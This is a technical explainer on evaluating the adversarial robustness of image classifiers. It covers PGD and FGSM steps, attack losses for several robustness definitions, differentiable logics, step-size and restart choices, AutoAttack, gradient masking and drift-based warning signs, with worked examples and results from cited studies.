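$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big]$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full α. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so moving the other pixels less would not reduce it.

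The projection Π returns the nearest allowed point. For images, an allowed point must be in the ε-ball and have every pixel between 0 and 1. Under L∞ both conditions set a range for each pixel, so the projection treats each pixel separately:

$$\Pi(x)_i = \min\big(\max(x_i,\ \hat{x}_i-\varepsilon,\ 0),\ \hat{x}_i+\varepsilon,\ 1\big)$$

With ε = 0.1, a pixel with a clean value of 0.95 can take any value from 0.85 to 1.

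Under L2, a large change to one pixel leaves less room for the others, so the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. If the result is more than ε from x̂, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε:

$$x' = x_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\qquad x'' = \hat{x} + \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|x'-\hat{x}\|_2}\Big)(x'-\hat{x})$$

A final clip puts each pixel of x″ between 0 and 1. Suppose that x̂ = (0.9, 0.5), ε = 0.25 and the proposed perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Halving it to fit the ball gives (0.15, 0.2). This makes the first pixel 1.05, which the clip reduces to 1. The final perturbation is (0.1, 0.2), with length about 0.22. The clip can't push a point out of the ball, because it only moves pixels closer to their clean values. The result is therefore always allowed, though it may not be the allowed point nearest to the proposed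 one.

L∞ and L2 steps can be very different. If the gradient for two pixels is (3, −0.1), an L∞ step moves both pixels by α, while an L2 step moves the first by almost α and the second by only about 0.03α.

### The one-step method behind PGD

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2015. FGSM starts at the clean input and takes a single L∞ step of size ε:

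$$x_{\mathrm{FGSM}} = \Pi\big[\hat{x} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(\hat{x}))\big]$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with no random start, one step and α = ε. If the attack loss is linear in the input, the gradient is the same everywhere and FGSM finds the worst point in the ball. In a real network the gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

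*Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021) defines PGD as FGSM repeated several times from the clean input. Taken literally, its formula makes every step as long as the radius, so each pixel can only be at its clean value or at one end of its range, leaving aside the limits at black and white. The sample code in Flinkow's lecture uses a step size of 0.01 with a radius of 0.001, so every step overshoots and the projection puts each pixel that moved at one end of its range. Steps this large work when the worst point is a corner of the cube, but they can miss violations elsewhere.

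### An attack loss for each definition

| Definition | Attack loss to increase | Violation when the loss is |
|---|---|---|
| CR | Largest other score minus the true class's score | 0 or more |
| SCR | Minus the true class's score | −η or more |
| SR | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ | above δ |
| LR | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖ | above L |

The CR loss in the table is the negative margin. Many attacks use cross-entropy instead, which can be written in terms of the logits z as

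$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,z_i-z_y}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy rises exactly when the true class's probability falls, so it fits SCR on softmax probabilities perfectly. For CR the fit is only approximate, because many lower-scoring classes can raise cross-entropy as much as one high-scoring class. Take a ten-class network whose true class has a logit of 1. If the other nine logits are all 0.9, the cross-entropy is 2.21 and the prediction is correct. If one of them is 1.1 and the other eight are −5, the cross-entropy is 0.75 but the prediction is wrong. PGD should therefore check the prediction at every point it visits, since checking only the point with the highest cross-entropy could miss a counterexample.

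When the network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can also round to zero in computer arithmetic because the probabilities of the other classes are so small. The negative margin doesn't have this problem, since it uses the logits directly.

Casadio and colleagues' networks clamp their scores, which can give any of these losses a zero gradient, because a score held at the limit doesn't change when the input changes slightly. A tester can avoid this by computing the attack loss from the scores before the clamp and checking the property on the scores after it.

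For LR, the attack has to find a point with a large ratio of output change to input change, and this point may lie well inside the ball. LR(ε, L) holds exactly when SR(r, Lr) holds for every radius r up to ε, because a point at distance r violates LR when its output has moved by more than Lr. So a tester can also search for LR violations by running the SR attack at several radii and calculating the ratio at every point.

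### A worked example with two logits

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two logits:

$$z_1 = 2a+b \qquad\qquad z_2 = a+1.5b$$

The clean point is (0.5, 0.5), where z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 1.25. The true class is 1, so the network classifies the point correctly, with a margin of 0.25. Both the input and output distances are L∞, and ε is 0.1.

The margin is z₁ − z₂ = a − 0.5b, so the CR attack lowers a and raises b to shrink it. With a random start at (0.52, 0.49) and a step size of 0.04, the attack moves to (0.48, 0.53), (0.44, 0.57), and then (0.40, 0.61), which the projection changes to (0.4, 0.6). There, z₁ = 1.4 and z₂ = 1.3. The network still predicts class 1, and neither logit has moved by more than 0.1.

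The SR attack starts from the same point but raises both inputs, because both logits increase with a and with b. It moves to (0.56, 0.53), then to (0.60, 0.57), where z₁ has already moved by 0.27. If it continues, it reaches the corner (0.6, 0.6), where z₁ = 1.8 and z₂ = 1.5. The output has moved by 0.3, which violates SR with δ = 0.2. The SR attack lowers both inputs from some other starting points and ends at (0.4, 0.4), where the output has also moved by 0.3.

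The SCR attack always lowers both inputs because that reduces z₁ fastest. The table shows the results of testing the corner each attack reaches against all four definitions, with η = 1.3 for SCR and L = 2.5 for LR.

| Attack | Corner | z₁, z₂ | CR | SCR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.4, 1.3 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| SCR | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2, 1.0 | holds | violated | violated | violated |
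| SR | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8, 1.5 | holds | holds | violated | violated |

Because the network is linear, the exact radius at which each definition fails is easy to find:

- **CR:** The smallest margin in the ball is 0.25 − 1.5ε. It reaches zero at ε = 1/6, where the logits tie, and beyond this radius the attack can make the network predict class 2.
- **SR:** The largest output change is 3ε, which exceeds 0.2 when ε is above 1/15.
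- **LR:** Moving both inputs equally in the same direction changes z₁ by three times as much. The ratio is 3 however small the change, so LR with L = 2.5 fails at every positive radius.

The CR attack is a poor test of SR and LR. It moves the output by exactly ε, so it wouldn't reveal an SR violation until ε passed 0.2, three times the true limit of 1/15. Its ratio of output change to input change is always 1, so it would never find an LR violation. The SR attack is just as poor a test of CR, because when it raises both inputs, it increases the margin and makes the prediction safer.

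### Why the SR attack needs a random start

At the clean input x̂, the SR loss is the distance between f(x̂) and itself, which is zero. A distance can't be negative, so x̂ is a minimum of the loss and the gradient there gives no useful direction. Software usually returns a gradient of zero or an undefined value. If the gradient is zero, its sign is zero too, and an attack that starts at x̂ never moves. FGSM from the clean input therefore can't test SR. CR and SCR attacks don't have this problem, because the gradient at x̂ usually shows how to lower the true class's score or margin.

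A small random move is enough to give the SR loss a nonzero gradient, but the direction the attack then follows may depend on where it starts. In the example, the two corners it can reach are equally bad. In a real network, one may violate SR while the other doesn't, so it helps to run the attack from several starting points.

The LR loss is 0/0 at the clean input x̂, so it also needs a random start. The start should be at least a minimum distance from x̂, because rounding error can inflate the ratio when the input has barely moved. If rounding changes the output by a millionth and the input has moved by a ten-millionth, rounding alone makes the ratio 10. Casadio and colleagues used a limit of L = 10, so a slightly larger rounding error would count as a violation.

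The LR ratio can also make PGD oscillate. In the two-logit example, suppose the attack is at (0.54, 0.51) and takes steps of 0.02. The ratio there is 2.25, and following the gradient lowers a and raises b, which moves the attack to (0.52, 0.53). The ratio there is 2.33, and the next step returns the attack to the first point. The attack alternates between the two points and never finds a ratio above 2.5, even though a ratio of 3 is available along the diagonal between them. Smaller steps solve the problem here, and so does increasing the output distance instead of the ratio.

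### Losses that are flat until the property fails

Flinkow and colleagues turn SR into the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|-\delta\big)$$

and use PGD to maximise it. As a training penalty this makes sense, because it is zero when the network satisfies SR and grows with the size of the violation. As an attack loss it has a serious flaw. Wherever the property holds, the loss is zero and so is its gradient. The attack gets no direction until it has already found a violation.

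In the two-logit example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, an attack with this loss never moves from (0.52, 0.49), because the output there has changed by only 0.03, which is below δ, so the loss is flat. A random start succeeds only if it lands on a violation, which makes PGD with this loss equivalent to random sampling. The violations fill two triangles in opposite corners of the square, together one-eighth of its area, so seven out of eight starts fail. An attack that maximizes the plain output distance reaches a violation from almost every start.

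The fix is simple. The attack should maximise the output distance itself, and the tester should compare it with δ at each point.

The flaw may not have affected Flinkow and colleagues' attack as badly as the formula suggests. Their ordinary MNIST network satisfied SR at 85.64% of random points, and they used 30 random restarts. If the attack had only sampled 30 random points per image, it would have missed violations on at least 0.8564³⁰ of the images, or about 1%, and probably on many more, because some images are harder to break than others. The attack failed on only 0.49%, which suggests that gradients helped it on this network.

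A flat loss is most harmful when the attack is used to compare networks. The attack still works on a fragile network, where many random starts land on violations, but it almost never makes progress on a network trained to satisfy SR, where few do. The trained network may well be more robust, but the flat loss exaggerates its advantage.

### One attack for all definitions, or one for each

To measure constraint security under several definitions of robustness, a tester can run one generic attack, usually with cross-entropy loss, and check the points it finds against each definition. Alternatively, the tester can run a separate attack for each definition, each with its own loss.

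A generic attack takes less work, but it can badly overestimate robustness under definitions it wasn't built for, as the CR attack did for SR in the example. It also guarantees some results regardless of the network. Casadio and colleagues set both δ and L to 10, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so any point that violates SR also violates LR. If both figures come from the same points, the network can't score better on LR than on SR.

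It isn't clear which design Casadio and colleagues used, because they don't state which loss the attack maximised during testing. They say in their introduction that each definition gives rise to its own attack, and they refer to "SR/ACR/LR attacks" (ACR is another name for SCR). But when they explain constraint security, they say that PGD always finds the perturbations and that the definition determines which ones count as adversarial, which sounds like one generic attack.

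Their PGD formula starts at the clean input, where an attack that maximizes the distance from the clean output would get stuck. With that attack, every network would have had perfect SR security, but many of theirs didn't. So they either used a different loss, such as cross-entropy or the distance from the label, or added a random start that the formula leaves out.

The uncertainty affects how to read their results. They found that networks did worst against LR attacks and took this as confirmation that stronger properties are harder to satisfy. This would be a finding about the networks if each definition had its own attack, but if they used one generic attack, it follows from the choice of δ and L. In that case, their SR and LR figures could also be too high, because a generic attack tries to change the class rather than move the output as far as possible.

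The safest approach is to run a separate attack for each definition and then check every point the attacks visit against all the definitions. The network has already computed its output at these points, so the extra checks take very little time. In the two-logit example, the SCR attack would have found the SR and LR violations too.

### Translating other properties into losses

Many useful properties aren't one of the four definitions, and writing an attack loss by hand gets harder as they become more complicated. A differentiable logic does it automatically, by translating each part of a logical formula into arithmetic. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, use these rules:

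$$L(s\le t)=\max(s-t,0) \qquad L(A\wedge B)=L(A)+L(B) \qquad L(A\vee B)=L(A)\cdot L(B)$$

The loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. "And" (∧) therefore becomes a sum of non-negative losses, which is zero only if all of them are, and "or" (∨) becomes a product, which is zero if any of them is. Flinkow and colleagues swap the two operations by mistake in their overview of logics. With a product for "and", a point that met only one of two conditions would count as meeting both.

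DL2 has no rule for "not", so it rewrites formulas to remove it. For example, "not s ≤ t" becomes "t < s". A strict inequality adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal, but this penalty has no gradient, so it doesn't guide the search.

Fischer and colleagues search for counterexamples by minimising the loss of the negated property. For SR, the negation is that the output has moved by more than δ. Leaving out the penalty for ties, the loss is

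$$\max\big(\delta-\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|,\ 0\big)$$

This loss falls steadily as the output moves away from f(x̂) and becomes flat only after the attack has succeeded. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow et al., 2024) credits DL2 with the idea of training on counterexamples but finds them by maximising the loss of the original property, which is flat until the attack succeeds. The two searches have the same logical goal, but only Fischer and colleagues' loss gives the attack a slope to follow before it succeeds.

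The same method produces an attack loss for CR. Fischer and colleagues write "the class is y" as a list of comparisons, one for each other class. The negation is that at least one other class scores as high as the true class, and its loss is the product of the gaps between the true class's score and each of the others. If the gaps are 1 and 10, reducing the small gap by 0.5 cuts the product from 10 to 5, while reducing the large gap by 0.5 cuts it only to 9.5. The attack therefore concentrates on the class with the smallest gap, much as it does with the negative margin.

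Other logics use different scales. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares DL2 with several fuzzy logics, which give truth values from 0 to 1, and with STL, which gives positive numbers for true and negative numbers for false. A signed scale suits attacks well because SR can be entered as δ minus the output distance, which starts positive, falls through zero as the output moves, and has a slope on both sides of zero.

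In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose feeding fuzzy truth values into existing attacks. Their example is the rule that a red, octagonal object is a stop sign. Small classifiers attached to the network's hidden layers estimate how red and how octagonal the object is. The attack then searches for an image that the network treats as red and octagonal but not as a stop sign. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

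The choice of fuzzy logic can decide whether such an attack works. Suppose the values for "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so "not a stop sign" has a value of 0.2. The three common ways to compute "and" give different truth values for the violation:

| Logic | Truth value of the violation | What the attack can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144 | All three values |
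| Gödel | min(0.9, 0.8, 0.2) = 0.2 | Only "not a stop sign" |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 2) = 0 | Nothing, because the value is flat |

Fischer and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, for the same flatness. In their example, the goal is to find a point where two variables both equal 1, starting with both at 0.2. Probabilistic Soft Logic's loss has a gradient of zero at the starting point, while following the gradient of DL2's loss increases both variables.

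No logic is best in every respect. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof that no "and" operation can have all three of these desirable features: its value rises whenever one part becomes more true, "A and A" has the same value as A, and the grouping of parts doesn't affect the value. The first feature is especially useful for attacks because progress on any part of a violation then changes the loss.

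### Building the search region

The distance limit is also part of the property, but Fischer and colleagues remove it from the formula and enforce it by projection, because including it in the loss works badly. A logit may have to fall by 10 to break the property, while the point may be only 0.05 outside the ball. The logit term then dominates the loss, and the search concentrates on lowering it and ignores the distance. Projection works for any region that has a fast projection method and is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Such regions include line segments and L1, L2 and L∞ balls.

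Some conditions have to stay in the loss. In one query, Fischer and colleagues look for an image that a network classifies as a truck and that differs from a given picture of a deer by more than 5 but less than 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The upper limit defines a cube, but the lower limit cuts a hole in it, so the region isn't convex.

Flinkow and colleagues handle properties of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". They turn P into a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input value, and Q into a loss. For SR on images, the box is the part of the ε-cube with valid pixel values. Their rules also allow "or" and "not" in P, but two boxes joined by "or" usually don't form a single box, in which case the tester has to attack each one separately. Applying "not" to a box gives the region outside it, which splits into up to two boxes per input value, or 1,568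 for a 784-pixel image.

A mistake in the box can invalidate the test. In one of Flinkow and colleagues' examples, a collision-avoidance network gives its highest score to the worst action. "Clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when another aircraft is distant and much slower, meaning that it is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or faster. In their formula for the box, however, the 60 appears among the lower limits. An attack on that box would test intruders flying at 60 feet per second or faster, almost all of which the property was meant to exclude. The attack loss is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the largest of the other scores.

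Flinkow's lecture code for the ε-ball around an image returns x̂ − ε and x̂ + ε without clipping them to the range 0 to 1. Unless another part of the program does this, the attack can report counterexamples that aren't valid images. The code does rescale the radius for networks that receive pixels divided by their standard deviation, as many do. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.4.

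The lecture code also measures SR and LR on different scales. For SR, it applies softmax and takes the L∞ distance between the probabilities, while for LR it uses L2 distances between the raw logits and between the inputs. The search region is still an L∞ cube. On a 784-pixel image, a point in that cube can be up to 28ε from x̂ in L2, so LR allows the logits to move by up to 28Lε rather than Lε. Testers using this code therefore can't compare L directly with δ/ε.

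Boxes are also too simple for some properties. Flinkow and colleagues tested a controller for a gliding drone that should follow the line y = −x. Whether the drone is above the line depends on both coordinates, so no box with fixed limits describes that condition exactly, and they used boxes around individual data points instead. Another option is to search a larger box and discard any counterexample that doesn't satisfy the original condition.

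*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should write each property once, in a language that software can translate for both training and verification. Two such languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, already exist. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verifiers, can only express whether a point with certain features exists, so the tester has to negate the property by hand. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. If the tester also writes the attack's loss by hand, the attack may test a slightly different property from the one the verifier checks.

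## Setting the search effort and detecting a failed attack

After choosing the definition, attack loss and radius, the tester must decide how thoroughly PGD should search. Extra searching can only improve the estimate, so the tester can try many settings and count an input as robust only if the attack fails under every setting.

### Steps, step size, restarts and random starts

The number of steps times the step size limits how far the attack can travel. Under L∞, a random start may lie near one side of the cube while the nearest violation lies near the opposite side, almost 2ε away. Ten steps of ε/10 can't cover that distance. Durgule used 20 steps of ε/4, which add up to 5ε, enough to cross the cube and change direction.

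Steps that are too short can make PGD weaker than the one-step FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, on classifiers of cybersecurity data, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM but became stronger once the step size reached about 0.05. The 0.01 came from dividing the largest radius by the number of steps. With that rule, an attack that starts at the clean input can reach the edge of the ball only if it never changes direction. The paper still recommends dividing each radius by the number of steps, which has the same drawback at every radius.

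Long steps cover the ball quickly but can jump over a violation. Suppose an attack can change only one pixel, the attack loss peaks when the change is 0.05, and the property fails only for changes between 0.045 and 0.055. Starting from the clean image with steps of 0.04, PGD moves to 0.04, overshoots to 0.08, then alternates between the two points forever. If the step size is cut to 0.01 when PGD returns to 0.04, the next step reaches 0.05.

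A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point. Without random starts, every run would follow the same path. If one run breaks a certain image with probability q, then r independent runs break it with probability

$$1-(1-q)^r$$

If each run independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 97% when q is 0.5 but only 5% when q is 0.01. A thousand gradient computations allow five runs of 200 steps or 100 runs of ten steps. Extra steps help when a run is still making progress, while extra restarts help when runs get stuck in different places.

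### How logit pairing survived the default settings

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. They reported that pairing clean images with their adversarial versions raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also proposed pairing clean images with each other or keeping the logits small, both of which take less computation.

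Later that year, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested these methods with much more search effort. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an L∞ radius of 0.3.

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 200 steps of about 0.2, one run | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small logits ("logit squeezing") | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
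| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two low-compute methods had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima where PGD could get stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

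The last two rows also change order. At the default settings, adding adversarial pairing to adversarial training seems to gain 1.4 points, but after 10,000 restarts the combination is 2.3 points behind adversarial training alone. That gap is only 23 images, so it isn't strong evidence that pairing does harm. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy under attack of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

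### When cross-entropy stops giving directions

More steps and restarts can't help if the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this happens with cross-entropy, whose gradient is

$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

When the network is very confident, both terms shrink. Under L∞, PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this does no harm until the computer rounds the terms to zero. In a two-class network with a margin of 20, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1, which removes the first term. With a margin of 110, the other class's probability is too small to store, so the second term disappears too.

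Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, but changing the attack loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy doesn't change the network's predictions, but it also made PGD much more effective.

The loss they designed for such networks is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

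$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 2, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100 or adding 50 to each does not change the loss. The loss is negative for a correct prediction and positive for a wrong one, so it matches classification robustness (CR).

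DLR needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) had to modify it before using it on two-class networks for reading ballots. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, which resulted in zero gradients.

Rescaling the logits may not be necessary in less extreme cases. The plain negative margin also avoids saturation, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, compared seven ways of scaling the logits and found that leaving them unscaled worked best. One possible reason is that the DLR loss also rises when the third-largest logit falls, which doesn't help change the prediction.

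Gao and colleagues broke more test images by attacking each wrong class separately. The ordinary margin loss targets whichever wrong class is currently closest, but another class may turn out to be easier to reach. With 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy broke 48.27% of the test images, the ordinary margin loss 49.13%, and separate attacks on each class 51.36%. The separate attacks also used more computation.

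If the tester measures standard robustness (SR) on softmax probabilities, saturation also leaves the attack with almost no gradient to follow. The tester can add runs that lower the margin, and check how far the probabilities have moved at every point. DLR can't replace the output distance for SR, because it ignores the scale of the outputs, which SR depends on.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also replaced the fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size in either of two cases:

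- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss hasn't improved since the last check, and the step size didn't change at that check.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found so far. In the one-pixel example, the alternating attack raises the loss on only half of its steps, so the first rule would shorten its steps. The tester only has to choose the number of steps.

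Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 networks, but average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single version. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule.

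AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses DLR to target nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that improve the attack's objective.

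Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic outputs. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, with drops of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The rankings also changed. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for a standard adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, the defence fell to 36.45% and the standard network to 44.04%.

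Every attack in AutoAttack failed badly on some network. On one network, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the DLR attack. On another, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced it only to 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues measured that AutoAttack takes 65 to 100 times as much computation as a 20-step PGD attack, depending on the version of AutoAttack.

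AutoAttack tests only CR. For SR, a tester can run Auto-PGD from a random start to maximise the output distance, and add a random search with the same objective.

### Gradient masking

A network has masked gradients when violations exist but following its gradients doesn't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the work of Athalye and colleagues and of Uesato and colleagues broke most of the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

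*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes two common causes of failed attacks. Some networks contain a step with no useful derivative, such as one that compresses the image. The attacker can run that step normally in the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient. Other networks use random numbers, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation.

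Since then, many evaluators have added separate checks for masking. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that failed attacks might explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks are more robust. They checked their PGD results with AutoAttack and with the tests from Pintor and colleagues. They found none of the known attack failures, and the larger networks were still more robust.

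*DRIFT* (2025) tests whether the gradient is correct by moving the input a tiny distance η both ways along a random direction v:

$$\frac{\ell(x+\eta v)-\ell(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

This measured slope should match the slope predicted from the gradient, and in *DRIFT* it usually did to within about 0.01. A mismatch reveals a faulty gradient, but an attack can still fail when the slopes match, because a correct gradient can lead to a poor local maximum.

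*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* illustrates how evaluators combine several checks in 2026, and how the checks can disagree. It tests a CIFAR-10 network with random internal states at an L∞ radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised networks | 76.63% |
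| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Adversarial examples made on another network | 70.59% |

The paper treats the steady decline under PGD, and the weaker result from Square Attack, as signs that the gradients are informative. But adversarial examples from the other network, a ResNet-50, succeeded on more images than any attack on the network itself. Ignoring the network's randomness, PGD and AutoAttack must therefore have missed violations on at least 5% of the images. The paper acknowledges that better attacks could lower its score. Its main result is a lead of more than five points over an earlier randomised defence that scored 71.29%, but this lead is unproven because the network's true robust accuracy is probably no higher than 70.59%.

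*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found no single procedure that detects gradient masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agent systems.

### When ten steps are not enough

A low-effort test can mislead even when the gradients are fine. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. None had been adversarially trained. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using 100 ImageNet classes.

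The attacks used the same 994 images for every network and stayed within an L2 radius of 0.25. The comparison covered attacks of 10 and 200 steps, using step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10 with five restarts for each. It also included the result of a one-step attack from the clean image. An image survived if the true class still scored higher than the class that ranked second on the clean image. The survival rate is the share of correctly classified images that survived.

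The extra steps affected the encoders very unevenly. ViT-B/16, an image transformer trained with labels, fell from 60.1% survival to 8.4%. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. The longer attacks took 41.03 GPU-hours instead of 2.15. Even 200 steps weren't enough for ViT-B/16, which fell to 5.9% in a later check with 500.

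Huang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the ten-step results. They start with the clean margin M between the true class and the runner-up. The gradient g of this margin gives a prediction of how far the margin can fall within the radius. Under L2 the predicted drop is S = ε‖g‖₂. They then measure the actual drop after one step, D₁, and after k steps, Dₖ, and define

$$\lambda=\frac{M}{S}\qquad \kappa=\frac{S-D_1}{S}\qquad \rho=\frac{D_k-D_1}{S}$$

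Slack, λ, is the clean margin measured in units of the predicted drop. Shortfall, κ, is how far the one-step attack fell short of the prediction. Drift, ρ, is how much further the margin fell when the attack took more steps. Together they give the margin after the attack, again in units of S:

$$m=\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho$$

The image survives if m is positive. Here are two invented images with the same m:

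| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin M | 6 | 5 |
| Predicted drop S | 4 | 4 |
| Drop after one step | 3 | 4 |
| Drop after ten steps | 5 | 4 |
| Slack λ | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Shortfall κ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drift ρ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remaining margin m | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After ten steps, the attack has failed on both images and left them with the same margin. The gradient at the clean image predicted the whole drop in image B's margin, and nine more steps added nothing. On image A, the later steps found a better direction than the first, so further steps may lower the margin more. If 200 steps lower A's margin by 6.8, ρ rises to 0.95 and m falls to −0.2, so the attack succeeds.

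Results on real images were similar. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues took images that had survived a 200-step attack and attacked them with 500 steps. The longer attack succeeded on none of the 478 images with low shortfall and low drift, but on 79 of the 283 with high shortfall and high drift.

The same pattern held across whole encoders. The median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the number of points an encoder later lost, while the ten-step survival rate had a correlation of −0.006 with that loss. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated.

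The second figure relates the ten-step score to the size of the drop, not to the 200-step score, so the ten-step and 200-step rankings can still agree. Suppose four networks score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% after ten steps and then lose 4, 8, 2 and 6 percentage points. The correlation between score and drop is zero, but the final scores of 76%, 52%, 38% and 14% keep the same order.

Some rankings did change. Huang and colleagues list results for 11 of the encoders under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which allows any wrong class. ConvNeXt-Small fell from 55.5% after ten steps to 28.0% after 100, which put it below ResNet-18, which fell only from 39.8% to 38.1%. Eight of the 55 pairs of encoders switched order. The two rankings still have a correlation of about 0.85, so the ten-step test gives roughly the right order overall but is badly wrong on some individual comparisons.

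Drift could help a tester with limited computing time choose which encoders to test for longer. If the tester has time for only 11 of the 42, picking the 11 with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Picking the 11 with the best ten-step scores finds five, about as many as picking at random. Drift gave similar correlations on 11 new encoders (+0.882) and under L∞ (+0.819). Its success as a predictor is not very surprising, since an attack that gained a lot from its first ten steps is likely to gain from more.

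Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with two methods. One made the loss more linear around each image, and the other reduced drift while protecting slack. The first reduced drift more, but the second left more images able to withstand 200 steps, 37.9% compared with 33.2%, because it also increased slack. With both methods, the share of images that withstood the attack still fell by at least 35 percentage points between ten and 200 steps.

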